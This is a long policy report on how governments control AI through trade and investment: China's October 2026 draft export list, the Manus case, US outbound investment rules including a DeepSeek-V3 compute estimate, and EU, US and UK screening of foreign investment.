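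Advice of this kind is less clear than a published rule about which investments it covers, how long clearance takes and what happens if a company goes ahead without asking. But after the Manus order, few founders would treat it as optional. The strongest start-ups can probably manage on Chinese money alone, but weaker ones may find it harder.

### The draft export list of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the export catalogue. It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

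The draft's outright bans on AI software are fairly narrow. They would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The draft would also ban exports of some methods for designing AI chips with stacked parts. The bans would not cover an ordinary commercial chatbot or shopping agent, though its developer might still need a licence to export the underlying technology.

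The ministries would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even models that contain restricted technology. The controls would apply when a company deploys such a model overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). For example, a bank in Jakarta could send questions to a restricted model on the developer's servers in China without a licence, but the developer would need one to install the model on the bank's own machines.

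China's approach is almost the reverse of what the US did to Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners even to use two of the company's models. The Chinese approach is much easier for developers to follow, because they know where they have installed a model but often don't know who is using it. It also helps Chinese business, because customers abroad can keep paying to use the models while the weights stay in China.

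Open-weight models are harder to control, because publishing one gives the weights to everyone. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open releases or research papers, so it would not affect the many Chinese models that people abroad have already downloaded. For new open-source exports, the ministries promise simpler licensing. That is still stricter than US law, which generally lets companies publish model weights without permission. China could also refuse to license an open release, which matters to countries that keep Chinese open models as a backup.

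The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics as saying that the requirement applied immediately, even to exports already under way. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, added that it could affect cross-border investments and company deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

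Registration has not stopped the leading developers so far. By 22 October, six days after the draft came out, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registering may have been easier for these two well-known companies than it would be for an obscure start-up, but the speed suggests that Beijing mainly wanted to know what was leaving the country and to be able to object.

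A rule like this might have applied to Manus in mid-2025. If its agent software had been on the list, the company would have had to tell the government before moving the code to Singapore, and officials could have refused permission while the team was still in China. They would not have needed to argue about jurisdiction over a foreign company or ask Meta to return what its engineers had already seen.

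### Beijing's reasons and the risk of driving founders away

The commerce ministry describes the new list as routine management of the technology trade that is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). It also says it wants to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of technology, a phrase in the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports its own, so it has more to protect.

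The claim that the revision is routine is partly right, since China's Ministry of Commerce had last adjusted the catalogue in July 2025. But adding 23 AI technologies at once is a large change, and the revision had reportedly been in preparation for months. In July 2026 a Trivium China podcast discussed reports that the ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about controls on model exports. The draft also came shortly after President Xi Jinping visited the United States, where the two countries agreed to start discussions on AI. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist at the Asia Society, saw the draft as a sign of how fragile the two countries' trade truce was.

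China has not officially explained the Manus order. Zhou thinks the government was worried about losing technology, data and skilled people, and saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. The concern about avoiding rules is the most convincing. Manus was a popular product without a frontier model of its own, and China could have managed without it. But if China had not opposed the sale, a more important developer might have tried the same thing. Trivium gives DeepSeek as an example.

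Trivium also makes the main argument against the order, which is that if founders expect Beijing to block a sale even after they have moved abroad, some will leave sooner and others will never start a company in China. Unclear rules make this worse, because founders who cannot tell which transfers are illegal have a reason to leave before developing any technology to transfer.

It is too early to know how many founders will leave China at the start. Leaving has drawbacks, since China has a large pool of AI engineers and investors willing to pay for them, and Manus's October funding shows that a company can do well without an American buyer. The founders most likely to leave are those who always hoped to sell to an American company. If they start developing their product in Singapore, they will have no Chinese technology to register and no Chinese company for the NDRC to review. Beijing's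 remaining option would be to stop them from leaving.

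## US limits on investing in Chinese AI companies

The United States restricts investment by its citizens and companies in Chinese AI developers, largely because investors bring advice and contacts as well as money. Since January 2025 the Treasury has banned some of these investments and required Americans to report others, depending on what the Chinese company's AI is for and how much computing power was used to train it. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed dropping those distinctions and banning most private investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI. The Chinese government has reportedly been discouraging some of the same deals by advising its AI companies to seek clearance before taking American money.

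### What investors bring besides money

President Biden began the US restrictions with an executive order in August 2023, partly out of concern about the advice, introductions and credibility that American investors give a start-up. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the new proposal, calls these the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment. In *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions*, Shalal (2026) reports that Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, said the programme was also about "the network, the supply chain" that follow the money, which export controls would struggle to reach.

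There is fairly good evidence that investors' help matters in general. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) examined new airline routes that shortened the trip between investors and American companies they had already backed. Because the investors had chosen the companies before the routes opened, any later improvement was unlikely to come from better selection. After the routes opened, the companies produced about three per cent more patents and were slightly more likely to be sold or listed on a stock exchange. The effect is modest, but it reflects only the value of easier visits, not the value of having the investor.

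The evidence about Chinese AI companies mostly concerns how often Americans were in a position to help them. The Georgetown centre that Toner runs found in 2023 that American investors had taken part in 401 of 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021 (about 17 per cent). Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, 37 per cent of the money raised in all 2,299, though much of it came from other investors in the same rounds. About nine in ten of the deals involving Americans were at the venture capital stage, when a young company has most use for advice.

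The effect of American investment is hard to measure in individual cases. Manus grew very quickly after the American firm Benchmark invested in it, but its agent had already attracted wide attention at launch, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the growth was due to Benchmark.

### From the 2023 order to the COINS Act

Biden's order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern and covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury published the detailed rules in November 2024.

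On 18 December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence law. The restrictions had rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke at any time, so the Act makes them harder to abandon. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that the Act's provisions last only seven years. The Act also extends the restrictions to supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

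The Act required the Treasury to write new rules, which it proposed on 22 October 2026. It is taking comments until 7 December and must issue a final version by 13 March 2027. The existing rules stay in force until then, and the new ones would not apply retroactively, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### The tests in force now

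The US Treasury's current regulations, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, sort AI investments by what the Chinese company's system is for and how many computing operations were used to train it. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

| What the Chinese company develops | Treatment under the current rule |
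|---|---|
| AI designed only for, or that the company intends for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| AI designed partly for military, intelligence or surveillance use | Notifiable |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots | Notifiable |
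| Any other model trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable |
| Other AI | Unrestricted |

By the rough calculation used earlier for the AI Diffusion Framework, 10^25 operations would occupy 800 Nvidia H100 chips for a year.

An American can make a notifiable investment without permission but must tell the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. If the Chinese company is on the Entity List, however, the investment is prohibited. Z.AI has been on that list since January 2025, so since then Americans could not have made private investments in it, even ones that would otherwise have required only notification.

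### DeepSeek-V3 under the current and proposed rules

Developers rarely publish a count of training operations, but an investor can estimate one from the number of weights (also called parameters) and the amount of training text, measured in tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

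DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, released in December 2024, gives 671 billion weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens. But V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the model, and only 37 billion weights work on any one token. The estimate should use that smaller number:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The computing power used to train DeepSeek's V3 model is 33 times the threshold for notification and about a third of the threshold for prohibition. If V3 were the only model considered, an American could buy a stake in DeepSeek under the current rule and only have to report it, as long as DeepSeek did not intend the model for military, intelligence or surveillance use. The proposed rule would prohibit the same investment because DeepSeek develops AI.

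An investor who ignored the mixture-of-experts design and multiplied by all 671 billion weights would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the current rule already bans the deal. Otherwise the result is fairly secure, since the category would change only if the estimate were too low by a factor of three. The estimate omits the later stages of training, but pre-training took about 96 per cent of V3's chip time, according to DeepSeek. However, the rule applies to everything a company develops, so an investment in DeepSeek would be prohibited if even one later model exceeded 10^25 operations.

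### What a compute threshold misses

Thresholds based on the number of training operations are poorly suited to companies that build on other developers' models. Manus had no foundation model of its own, so the thresholds were largely irrelevant to it, even though Meta valued it at about $2 billion.

Distillation causes a similar problem. Suppose a start-up takes an open model with seven billion weights and trains it on four billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. By the same formula, the start-up's own training takes about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, roughly 600 times below the threshold for notification. The count leaves out the computing that went into the stronger model, whose abilities the start-up is trying to copy.

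Thresholds also go out of date as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model as capable as one that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train would take only 10^25 three years later, and would no longer exceed the limit. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, which doesn't add to the operations counted for training. Investors usually have to rely on the company's own figures.

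The Treasury said it proposed scrapping the thresholds because rapid advances over two years had cast doubt on "regulating or even distinguishing the most advanced models", as quoted by Shalal. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) suggests watching whether the Commerce Department reaches the same conclusion about its export controls on AI.

Without thresholds, the government would treat a frontier developer and a maker of crop-spraying drones alike. The Treasury could have lowered the thresholds or required notification for every AI company, which would have let it see more deals without banning them all. A ban is simpler to follow because investors will no longer need to estimate a company's training compute, but it will stop many investments that pose little risk.

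### Which investments the proposal would ban

The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because President Trump renamed it in an executive order of 29 September, according to Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*. The ban covers much more than the name suggests. Rhodium Group reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. The law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) confirms that the proposal would replace the current categories with a single prohibition on investing in developers of any such system. No AI activity would remain in the category that requires only notification, although some work on chips would.

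The ban would apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised in the United States and their foreign branches, and to anyone in the country. They would also have to take all reasonable steps to stop foreign firms they control from making prohibited deals. A US citizen who is a partner at a Paris fund could not knowingly approve the fund's investment in a Chinese robotics start-up, but French colleagues could approve it without the American. The rule would cover purchases of shares, loans that can be converted into shares, joint ventures and operations built from scratch, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026).

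China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia are the countries of concern. The Treasury left out Venezuela because Maduro's government no longer exists. For AI, the list matters mainly because it includes China, which has far more AI companies that Americans might want to invest in than the other four countries.

A company would count as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, has its headquarters, management or main operations there, or is at least half Chinese-owned. It would also count if a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management through shares, a contract or some other means. A start-up could therefore move to Singapore and still be off limits to American investors if its founders remained Chinese citizens and ran it. Taken literally, the wording could also cover a London company whose chief executive is a Chinese citizen, even if its work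 has no connection to China.

The Treasury does not plan to publish a list of the companies it considers covered by its investment rules. Investors would have to find out for themselves who controls a start-up and whether its product involves AI, which could be slow for a small fund with no staff in China.

### What the $50,000 exemption covers

The proposed rule exempts investments of up to $50,000, but only if investors would otherwise have to report them, according to Inside BCI. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) adds that the $50,000 is a cumulative total over the previous 12 months, so an investor could not qualify by splitting one deal into several. Less detailed reports make the exemption sound broader. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the rule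 as applying only to investments of more than $50,000, and Shalal lists smaller deals among the general exceptions.

The exemption would therefore not apply to direct investments in AI, all of which would be prohibited. An American would break the rule by investing $5,000 in a friend's AI start-up in Shenzhen, but could invest the same amount in a Chinese company in a notifiable part of the chip industry without reporting it.

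Because the concern was the help investors give, most of the other exceptions cover investors who give little or none. Americans could still buy publicly traded shares, unless they got a board seat or other rights beyond those of an ordinary small shareholder. Someone who buys a few shares of MiniMax, for instance, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, gives the company no advice. Limited partners, the outside investors in a fund, normally leave the management of its companies to others. They could commit up to $2 million, or more if the fund gave a binding assurance not to use their money for a prohibited deal.

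The rules allow ordinary bank lending and deals under binding funding commitments made before the final rule took effect. Investors can also ask the Treasury to exempt a deal that serves the US national interest. Licensing and supply contracts are generally outside the rules because they are not investments, even though a licence can transfer know-how more directly than a shareholding. Export controls may still apply to the technology in these contracts.

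### The Benchmark inquiry and the first fine

The first well-known test of the programme was Benchmark's investment in Manus. In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark about the deal. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply, because Manus built its agent on other companies' models and its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A general-purpose agent with no large model of its own did not clearly fit any restricted category, and the incorporation abroad left some doubt about whether the company was Chinese, although its engineers were then working in China.

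Manus moved to Singapore soon afterwards, and Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review. There is no public record of a penalty against Benchmark. The proposal would close both gaps for future deals by covering agent software and considering where a company does most of its work and who directs it. Rhodium Group thinks this part of the proposal is probably meant to prevent another case like Manus.

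The first penalty came in July 2026. The Treasury fined a US company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, ABC News reported. The fine was more than twice the investment, so companies have good reason to check what their subsidiaries are buying. But it punished a failure to report, so it is weak evidence that the programme stops harmful deals. If the proposal becomes law in its current form, a similar investment would be illegal even if the company reported it.

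The proposal would allow civil penalties up to the maximum in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law. That maximum is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, about $378,000 in 2025, whichever is larger. For a $75 million investment like Benchmark's, it would be $150 million. The Treasury could also make an investor sell its stake, but the company would keep the benefit of any advice it had already received.

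The programme has few staff. Congress authorised up to $150 million for it, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and permission to hire seven people, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The Treasury received about 100 notifications across AI and semiconductors in the programme's first 21 months. Officials also look for unreported deals, but a small team will struggle to spot a private investment made through several companies in different countries.

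### The European Commission's request for reviews

The European Union has been much more tentative. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' and investors' deals outside the EU in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, going back to the start of 2021. The main aim was to find out whether European investment was giving others access to sensitive technology, since few governments kept track of it. The recommendation did not single out China or ask governments to ban anything.

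The Commission asked for a progress report by July 2025 and a full one by the end of June 2026, but its recommendation did not bind governments. In January 2026, a year after the recommendation, Skadden still described the EU as having begun to consider its own programme. Any binding limits would require new legislation, either at EU level or in individual countries.

A European fund can replace an American one in a Chinese AI company's next funding round. The COINS Act encourages US agencies to help allies set up programmes similar to the US one. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use economic security clauses in recent trade deals to press its trading partners harder, partly because American companies will complain that the rules put them at a disadvantage. For now, the US rule would restrict European funds mainly where they have American partners or investors.

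### Whether Chinese companies need American investors

Critics of the restrictions point out that China has plenty of money. DeepSeek developed V3 with funding from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, and Manus raised more than $500 million in October 2026, when Benchmark was not among the named investors. US venture capital investment in China was also falling before there were any restrictions. The data company PitchBook put it at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before Biden's order.

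Much of the know-how about building start-ups has already reached China, and an investment ban cannot reverse that. HSG, one of the investors in Manus, was the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known firms, until the two agreed to separate in 2023. Its partners learned the business at Sequoia and can advise a founder in Beijing without any American involvement. The usual argument for the limits, that American investors' help is harder to replace than their money, was therefore probably more convincing ten years ago.

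American firms can still offer some things that Chinese ones mostly cannot, including close contacts and credibility with US customers. These matter most to companies that want to sell abroad, as Manus did, and less to the companies that worry Washington most, those that serve Chinese customers or the Chinese state. The loss of American advice under the ban is therefore likely to have only a small effect on the military use of Chinese AI.

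Another argument for the ban is that Americans should not pay for an adversary's weapons or surveillance, even if someone else would. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". This is a good reason to prohibit investment in companies that work for China's armed forces, but a weaker one for a company that makes a translation app. The current rule already prohibits investment in companies whose AI is meant for military use.

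The ban would also reduce what the US government knows about Chinese AI companies. An American on the board of one of these companies sees its plans and hears about its technical problems, and under the current rule, investors notify the Treasury of many investments in such companies. If the proposal takes effect, only Americans with an exemption will have new AI deals of this kind to report, and officials will have to learn about these companies in other ways.

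## Screening foreign buyers of AI companies in the European Union and the United States

In June 2026 the European Union adopted a law on screening foreign investment, Regulation 2026/1386. From 17 January 2028, every member state will have to require foreign investors to get approval before investing in certain AI developers. In the United States, a single federal committee, CFIUS, already reviews such deals, including some for small stakes. Both systems focus on ownership, so a foreign company can sometimes avoid them by licensing the technology or hiring the people who developed it.

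### Why the EU replaced its 2019 law

In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, a leading German maker of industrial robots, and the German government allowed the sale. The deal alarmed several European governments, and in 2019 the EU passed its first screening law. The law let member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, share information about foreign investments and comment on each other's cases, but it did not require any country to screen investments.

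The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) describes how earlier gaps let investors buy sensitive assets in countries with no screening system and so gain a way into the EU's single market. National laws also covered different sectors and used different thresholds, and some let buyers complete a deal before officials had cleared it. Raphaël Glucksmann, who led the European Parliament's work on the new law, said it was "closing a chapter of European naivety", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Protecting EU strategic sectors from risky foreign investments* (2026).

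Another gap in the 2019 law emerged after Hungary stopped Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian building-materials company, from buying a Hungarian quarry business. Xella's chain of owners included companies in Germany, Luxembourg and, further up, Bermuda. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law did not apply, because the buyer itself was an EU company. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the old law covered such indirect purchases only where there was evidence of circumvention. A Chinese company with a genuine European subsidiary could therefore buy through it without triggering the EU rules, although many countries' own laws covered these purchases. The new law covers purchases by EU subsidiaries that foreign investors control.

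The requirement for every EU country to have a screening system will change little, because they all have one now. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU FDI State of the Union 2025* (2025) counted 25 active systems among the 27 member states, and Cyprus introduced the last one in April 2026. Governments can also no longer choose whether to screen AI, which is a bigger change.

### Which AI developers the EU law covers

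The law sets a minimum list of sectors in which a foreign investment needs prior approval. Besides AI, the list includes military and dual-use goods, semiconductors, quantum technology and some infrastructure. An AI company is on the list if it researches or develops technology for either of the following, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU define them:

- general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application"
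- "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or "AI systems based on such models"

The terms "general-purpose model" and "systemic risk" come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The Commission's guidance uses 10^23 training operations as a rough minimum for such a model. A model has systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations. The US Treasury's current outbound investment rules use the same two figures.

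The second criterion could cover far more companies than the few that train frontier models. Suppose a Dublin start-up that has never trained a large model builds an agent for accountants on one of OpenAI's most advanced models. A foreign buyer would seem to need approval, because the start-up develops a system based on a model with systemic risk. The same would be true of a company like Manus. National authorities may read the wording more narrowly to avoid reviewing investments in a great many ordinary software companies.

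Some military AI meets neither criterion. Software that only picks out vehicles in drone footage, for example, may not use a general-purpose model. An investment in its developer would still need approval if the software is on the EU's military or dual-use lists.

The first criterion is also ambiguous, because "suitable for" could apply to the systems alone or to both the systems and the models. If it applies only to the systems, the law covers every general-purpose model, and its separate mention of models with systemic risk is redundant. It therefore makes more sense to read the phrase as applying to both. That reading may not exclude many companies, though, since a model that can write code and analyse images is probably suitable for some kind of defence work.

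### Who decides in the EU

The country where the target company is established reviews the investment. Its officials have 45 days for an initial review and can then open an in-depth investigation. Each country sets its own time limit for that investigation. Officials can approve the deal, attach conditions, prohibit it or order the buyer to undo it. Conditions may restrict the investor's voting rights or its access to sensitive technology. Officials may block a deal only if no other measure would address the risk.

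Other member states can comment on the deal, and the Commission can issue an opinion. The country reviewing the deal must consider their views and explain any disagreement, but it makes the final decision. If France and the Commission both objected to a Chinese stake in a Portuguese AI developer, Portugal could still approve it. National governments kept this power because the EU treaties make national security their responsibility.

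An EU government must always tell the other member states about an investment in a listed sector if a foreign state controls the buyer, if the buyer is under EU sanctions, or if a government has previously refused one of the buyer's investments. In most other cases, it has to tell them only if it opens an in-depth investigation and the target either takes part in certain EU programmes or belongs to a group with subsidiaries in other member states. A private Chinese investor could therefore buy into a small AI company in one member state without the other 26 being told.

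The law forbids discrimination between foreign countries, so an American buyer of a French AI developer needs the same approval as a Chinese one. Officials can still treat the two differently once they assess the risk. They must consider, for instance, whether the investor's home country can force the investor to share information with intelligence services without due process. This description fits China's 2017 intelligence law well, though the screening law does not name China.

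The European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) justify prior approval by arguing that a foreign investor may gain irreversible access to critical technology once a deal is complete. The Manus case supports this argument, since Meta's engineers kept what they had learned. If a buyer fails to seek required approval, authorities will have at least two years after completion to review the deal. For deals that do not need prior approval, the period will be between 15 months and five years.

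### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS dates from 1975. The Treasury chairs it, and its other members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice and Commerce. Until 2018 it could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business, so Chinese investors could buy minority stakes in Silicon Valley start-ups without a review. Congress changed this with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, whose main rules took effect in February 2020.

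CFIUS can now review a stake of any size in a company that works with critical technology, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as long as the investor also gets one of three things:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings or a right to nominate a member
- a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

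CFIUS cannot review an investment that gives the investor neither control nor any of these. For example, a fund that buys two per cent of an AI company and receives only its annual accounts learns little about how to train a model.

American investment screening law has no separate category for AI companies. "Critical technology" mostly means technology already under export control, so a developer's status depends largely on what is on BIS's control list. When the Commerce Department removed the entry for closed model weights in November 2026, it eliminated the most obvious reason to count a frontier developer as a critical technology company. The developer could still be covered if it makes other controlled products or if it holds, for example, identifiable health or financial data on more than a million people. CFIUS can also review any deal that gives a foreigner control, whatever the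 company makes.

Most filings are voluntary, but filing is compulsory if the American company makes critical technology that would need an export licence to go to the investor or its main owners. It is also compulsory if a foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of the investor and the investor is buying at least 25 per cent of a company in one of the sensitive categories. In both cases, the parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal. If they don't, they can be fined up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

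Companies often file even when they don't have to, because CFIUS can open a review on its own initiative. That power never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). But once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it normally can't reopen the case unless the companies misled it or broke its conditions.

### Conditions, presidential orders and the fast track for allies

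Companies can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A full notice leads to a 45-day review and, if necessary, an investigation of up to 45 more days. If CFIUS finds a risk, it usually tries to negotiate conditions. Examples in its report on 2025 include banning the transfer of trade secrets, separating computer networks, restricting contact between the company and its investor, and requiring a government-approved security officer. Officials were monitoring 234 such sets of conditions at the end of the year and made 40 site visits.

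Conditions like these protect files better than they protect what an investor's director hears at a board meeting.

If conditions would not be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The president can prohibit the deal or order the investor to sell. Many companies abandon the deal before this point.

The Trump administration wants faster reviews for investors from friendly countries. In 2025 the Treasury launched a pilot called the Known Investor Program, which collects detailed information about investors before they have a deal to file. CFIUS still has to review each deal, but it has less to find out when one arrives. Separately, some investors from four countries outside the EU (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) are exempt from compulsory filing and from reviews of stakes that don't give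 them control.

### A 15 per cent stake bought through Luxembourg

An example makes the differences between the two systems easier to see. Suppose a private Chinese technology company's Luxembourg subsidiary buys 15 per cent of an AI developer and gets a seat on its board.

If the developer is American, the Luxembourg address makes no difference, because CFIUS looks at who owns the buyer. The stake probably doesn't give the buyer control, but the board seat is enough for a review if the developer works with critical technology or sensitive data. If the developer makes software that would need an export licence for China, the companies must file with CFIUS before the deal closes. If it makes only an ordinary chatbot, with no controlled technology and little sensitive data, CFIUS may have no power over the stake. CFIUS would have to argue that other rights in the contract, such as a veto over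 major decisions, amounted to control.

If the developer is in an EU country and the deal closes before 17 January 2028, the 2019 law will normally not apply, because the buyer is a Luxembourg company, so the result depends on national law. Germany's rules cover foreign owners who buy through EU companies, but the usual threshold for the kinds of AI they list has been 20 per cent of the votes. A 15 per cent stake is therefore too small, unless the board seat and other rights give the buyer as much influence as a larger shareholder. Another country might have a lower threshold or not screen such purchases at all.

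From January 2028 the EU law will cover the Luxembourg subsidiary. If the developer meets one of the two AI criteria, the remaining question is whether the stake allows "effective participation in the management or control" of the company. The preamble mentions significant board representation as one sign of this, so one seat on a board of five might well count.

Even then, the stake might escape review. The law lets member states set thresholds of voting rights, and Baker McKenzie describes the duty to screen as applying only to deals that meet the national threshold. A country with a 20 per cent threshold might therefore argue that it need not screen a 15 per cent stake. The Commission could reply that national rules must not undermine the law's purpose by ignoring an influential board seat. Investors cannot be sure which view will prevail until governments publish their new rules.

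In the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government of a deal that takes its stake above 25 per cent of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including some kinds of AI. The buyer cannot close such a deal until officials have cleared it, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The 15 per cent stake would not need a notification, but ministers could still call it in for review if the buyer gained material influence over the company, which a board seat might give it.

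### How often governments intervene

The US, EU and UK screening systems all let most deals through. The US figures come from CFIUS's report on 2025, and the EU figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released fifth annual report* (2025). For the UK, the number of reviews comes from Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*, and the number of orders comes from Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

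| | United States, 2025 | EU member states, 2024 | United Kingdom, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 207 full notices and 140 short declarations | 3,136 | 1,220 notified deals reviewed |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 notices (7%) | 9% of formally screened deals | 8 |
| Blocked | 2 by the president (1% of notices) | 1% of formally screened deals | 1 |

The American row for blocked deals leaves out seven that companies abandoned because CFIUS could find no conditions that would resolve its security concerns, or because the companies rejected the conditions it proposed. Including them brings the total to nine. Companies also withdrew and refiled 37 of the 207 notices within the year, so the notices cover at most 170 separate deals. Security concerns therefore ended at least five per cent of the deals that went through the full process. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual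 Report* (2026) also states that the true rate of blocked and conditional deals is higher than the raw statistics suggest.

This doesn't mean that the United States is stricter than Britain, because most CFIUS filings are voluntary and companies with harmless deals can often choose not to file, whereas 1,135 of the 1,324 notifications Britain received were compulsory. British officials selected only 54 of the 1,220 notified deals for a full review and called in another six that nobody had notified. The nine final orders equal 15% of those 60 cases, compared with less than 1% of all notifications, though some of the orders may relate to cases called in earlier.

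A low number of blocked deals may mean that few foreign buyers are dangerous, or that the dangerous ones no longer try. Chinese investors filed 33 full notices with CFIUS in 2025, more than investors from any other country, but that figure includes refilings. They made only eight of the filings involving American critical technology companies, compared with 20 by Japanese investors. Chinese buyers may be avoiding deals they expect CFIUS to stop, or China's own limits on investing abroad may be holding them back.

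None of these figures gives a block rate for AI companies. The closest comes from Britain, where AI was the fifth most common area for deals that ministers called in during 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*. Even so, the British government has proposed narrowing compulsory notification for AI, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), just as the EU is introducing such a requirement.

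### Two AI deals that governments stopped

CFIUS must keep its cases confidential, so the public usually learns about them from company announcements or leaks. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its stake in Rain AI. Rain was a Californian start-up designing AI chips, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early investor. Prosperity7 had led a $25 million funding round in 2022. The case shows that CFIUS can act after a deal has closed, and against a minority investor from a country friendly to the United States. Officials didn't explain their concerns. One plausible concern is that Saudi Arabia's close business ties with China might have given Chinese companies access to Rain's designs.

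In the British case, which involved no shares, ministers stopped the University of Manchester in July 2022 from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The technology lets a camera sensor process images itself instead of sending them to a separate computer, which is useful in robots and drones. Ministers thought it could help build military capabilities. The deal was the first they had blocked under the 2021 Act.

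Ministers could intervene in a licence because the British law covers purchases of both companies and assets, including designs and other intellectual property. The government must also publish a notice of every final order, according to its page *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). The notices are short, but they give other universities and companies a better idea of what officials will object to than CFIUS's anonymous statistics do.

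### What screening misses

American and European screening would probably not have covered the Manchester licence. The EU law covers investments that give the buyer a role in running a company, which a licence alone does not do. An early version of the 2018 American bill would have let CFIUS review some arrangements in which an American company shares intellectual property with a foreign partner, but large technology companies objected, and Congress left such transfers to export controls. A foreign company may therefore be able to license AI know-how that isn't on a control list, even if CFIUS would have stopped it from getting the same know-how through a purchase.

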